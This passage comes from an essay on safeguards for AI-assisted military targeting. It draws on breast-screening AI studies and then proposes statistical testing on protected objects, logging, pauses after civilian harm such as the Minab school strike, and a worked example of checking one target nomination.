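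Breast screening is a useful comparison because two people routinely check the same case and researchers often learn later whether they were right. In Germany, two radiologists read each set of mammograms independently, and any case that either finds suspicious goes to a conference for discussion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in this programme. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used AI.

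The software tagged 57 percent of all examinations as normal and 1.5 percent as highly suspicious. It left the rest unclassified, much like labelling a target "unknown". Radiologists first read the suspicious examinations without an alert. If they saw nothing wrong, the software marked a region and prompted them to look again. It showed 2,233 of these alerts. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of them, so they did not just defer to the machine. The 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

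With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. However, they chose case by case whether to use the software, and its maker employed some of the researchers. In most cases, the radiologists saw the software's "normal" tag before they read the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on those examinations and 30 on unclassified ones.

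A randomised Swedish trial called MASAI supports the main result. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports that the trial found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading work. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell by 12 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison fails because a false alarm does more harm in targeting than in cancer screening. About 85 percent of the women recalled in the German study did not have cancer, which is tolerable because a recall leads only to more tests. An air force that attacked on evidence of that quality would mostly hit the wrong targets. In targeting, the alert would have to work in the opposite direction, prompting a second look when a reviewer approves a target.

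Screening programmes also find out about many of their misses, because a missed tumour usually grows. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the mammograms of 119 cancers that had appeared between screenings. Radiologists found visible signs in 37 of them. Armed forces seldom get such reliable follow-up, and their opponents can use decoys. Double reading also depends on the image showing the right patient. Similarly, two careful target reviewers who rely on the same outdated record will both approve a strike on the school.

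### Testing on what must not be hit

Developers usually test recognition software on the objects it is meant to find. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks them to include realistic civilian activity and enemy deception in these tests, and asks armed forces to use the software only for tasks and settings in which it has been tested. A suitable test would be to show the software hospitals, schools and ambulances and count how many it reports as military.

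Suppose the requirement is that the software misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000 protected objects. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without an error show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A test that allows one error needs about 4,700 trials, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. Testers have to choose how many errors to allow before they start, or they could keep adding trials until the software passed. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still fail the 3,000-trial test about a quarter of the time.

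The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one video of one hospital provide little more evidence than a single trial. A pass applies only to the conditions tested. Four types of protected object, three kinds of terrain and two sensors make 24 combinations, which would take 72,000 trials at 3,000 each. With 300 trials each, or 7,200 in all, testers could show only that the error rate was below 1 in 100 for each combination.

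Some of the test images should come from regions, seasons and viewing angles that were absent from the training data. The software will probably recognise fewer objects in them, but it should also return "unknown" more often. If it doesn't, its confidence scores are unsafe to use in those conditions.

Each new version needs another test. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of screening software, found that an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers with the highest risk score from 87.1 to 93.5 percent, but the share stayed at about 45 percent for cancers that appeared between screenings. An update to Maven could similarly improve its recognition of tanks but not of ambulances. Repeating the test takes little work once testers have the images, but they need to add new ones so that developers can't tune the software to the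 old set.

Even an image model with a perfect test score would not have protected the Minab school, since no image model is known to have misread it. Testers would also need to give the whole targeting staff outdated records of known schools and see whether they approve any of the schools as targets.

### Logs and a pause after grave harm

A useful log would keep the target record as it stood at the time, its sources, the model version, what each reviewer saw and any override. It could show whether the warning about Minab appeared on Maven's screen. Storing this information costs little, but getting the right people to read it may be harder.

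Cohen reports that the first two stages of the standard damage assessment were complete within a week of the Minab strike and indicated U.S. responsibility. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Central Command also shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although sources said it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A U.S. official said that the independent investigation had replaced the third stage. That may justify skipping a duplicate review, but it is a poor reason to withhold the lessons from other commanders. An inspector outside the command would need direct access to the logs.

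Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should lead to the relevant system's suspension from comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. He compares this with the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops new releases once failures exceed an agreed level. Armed forces already accept such pauses for aircraft. The United States, for example, grounded its Osprey fleet after a fatal crash in November 2023.

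A narrow pause would disrupt operations less. After Minab, the Pentagon could have stopped nominating buildings whose records had not been updated and continued to use Maven against missile launchers. The early assessments took a week, so the pause could have covered most of the month that remained in the campaign. An enemy might invent deaths to trigger a pause, so the command would first compare the reported location with its own aimpoints. There is no direct evidence yet that pausing a targeting system reduces later harm.

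### When delay costs lives

Retired general David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules in Afghanistan once led U.S. forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

Deptula blames those delays on policy, including a demand for complete certainty that some strikes would harm no civilians. The measures described here would usually add minutes or hours. Suppose that delaying strikes on 100 supposed depots by six hours lets the enemy use one of them in an attack that kills five people. If the checks also reveal that two of the others are civilian buildings where strikes would have killed ten people each, the delay saves a net 15 lives. For 100 launchers that are about to fire, a delay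 could easily lose more lives than it saves.

Care and effectiveness may also conflict less than the objection assumes. Crootof cites research which found that as the rate of civilian harm in special operations missions fell, their success rate rose. Better units could explain both trends, so this does not prove that checks make missions succeed. But a missile that hits a school instead of a launcher leaves the launcher intact. Admiral Cooper told Central Command's forces in May that their commitment to the law of war was "not a constraint on our lethality", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026).

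Deptula's objection remains strong for a target like Mullah Omar, who may leave a house within the hour. Under any procedure, a commander would have to choose between losing such a target and attacking on weaker evidence.

### One nomination, start to finish

Suppose at 8:00 the software nominates a building on the edge of a town as a target. The database lists it as an army vehicle depot, and an image model has detected six trucks in the yard, with a confidence score of 0.93.

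The nomination stops immediately because the building's function was last confirmed eight years ago and the limit is 90 days. At 9:10 a reviewer opens a new satellite image without seeing the record or the model's output. She notes trucks, parked cars, an open gate and no guards. Then she sees the model's output, which also reports trucks but lists the building's function as "unknown".

A search of the no-strike list finds nothing within 300 metres. But the list comes from the same database as the target record, and the building is in a town, so the aimpoint stays locked against a strike. A second reviewer, who has not read the first reviewer's notes, searches outside the database. An open map marks the site as a technical college, and a local newspaper has a photograph of students repairing a truck. The enemy could have faked the map entry, so the reviewer asks for a drone to fly over. At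 13:00 it films about 80 young people walking out for lunch.

The validating officer rejects the target at 13:30. The checks have taken five and a half hours, but only about 70 minutes of the reviewers' time. Staff correct the record, add the college to the no-strike list and look for other records of the same age from the same source.

If the drone had filmed soldiers loading ammunition, staff would have estimated the civilian harm and could have attacked that afternoon, using an alert like the one Lewis and Ilachinski propose to warn them if civilians approached. A rocket launcher seen in open country that morning could have passed the checks in minutes, using live video, a second sensor and an automatic no-strike search. The checks could still fail to identify the college. If it had opened only the week before and the drone had come on a holiday, the reviewers would have found six trucks,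 an empty building and no mention of a school.
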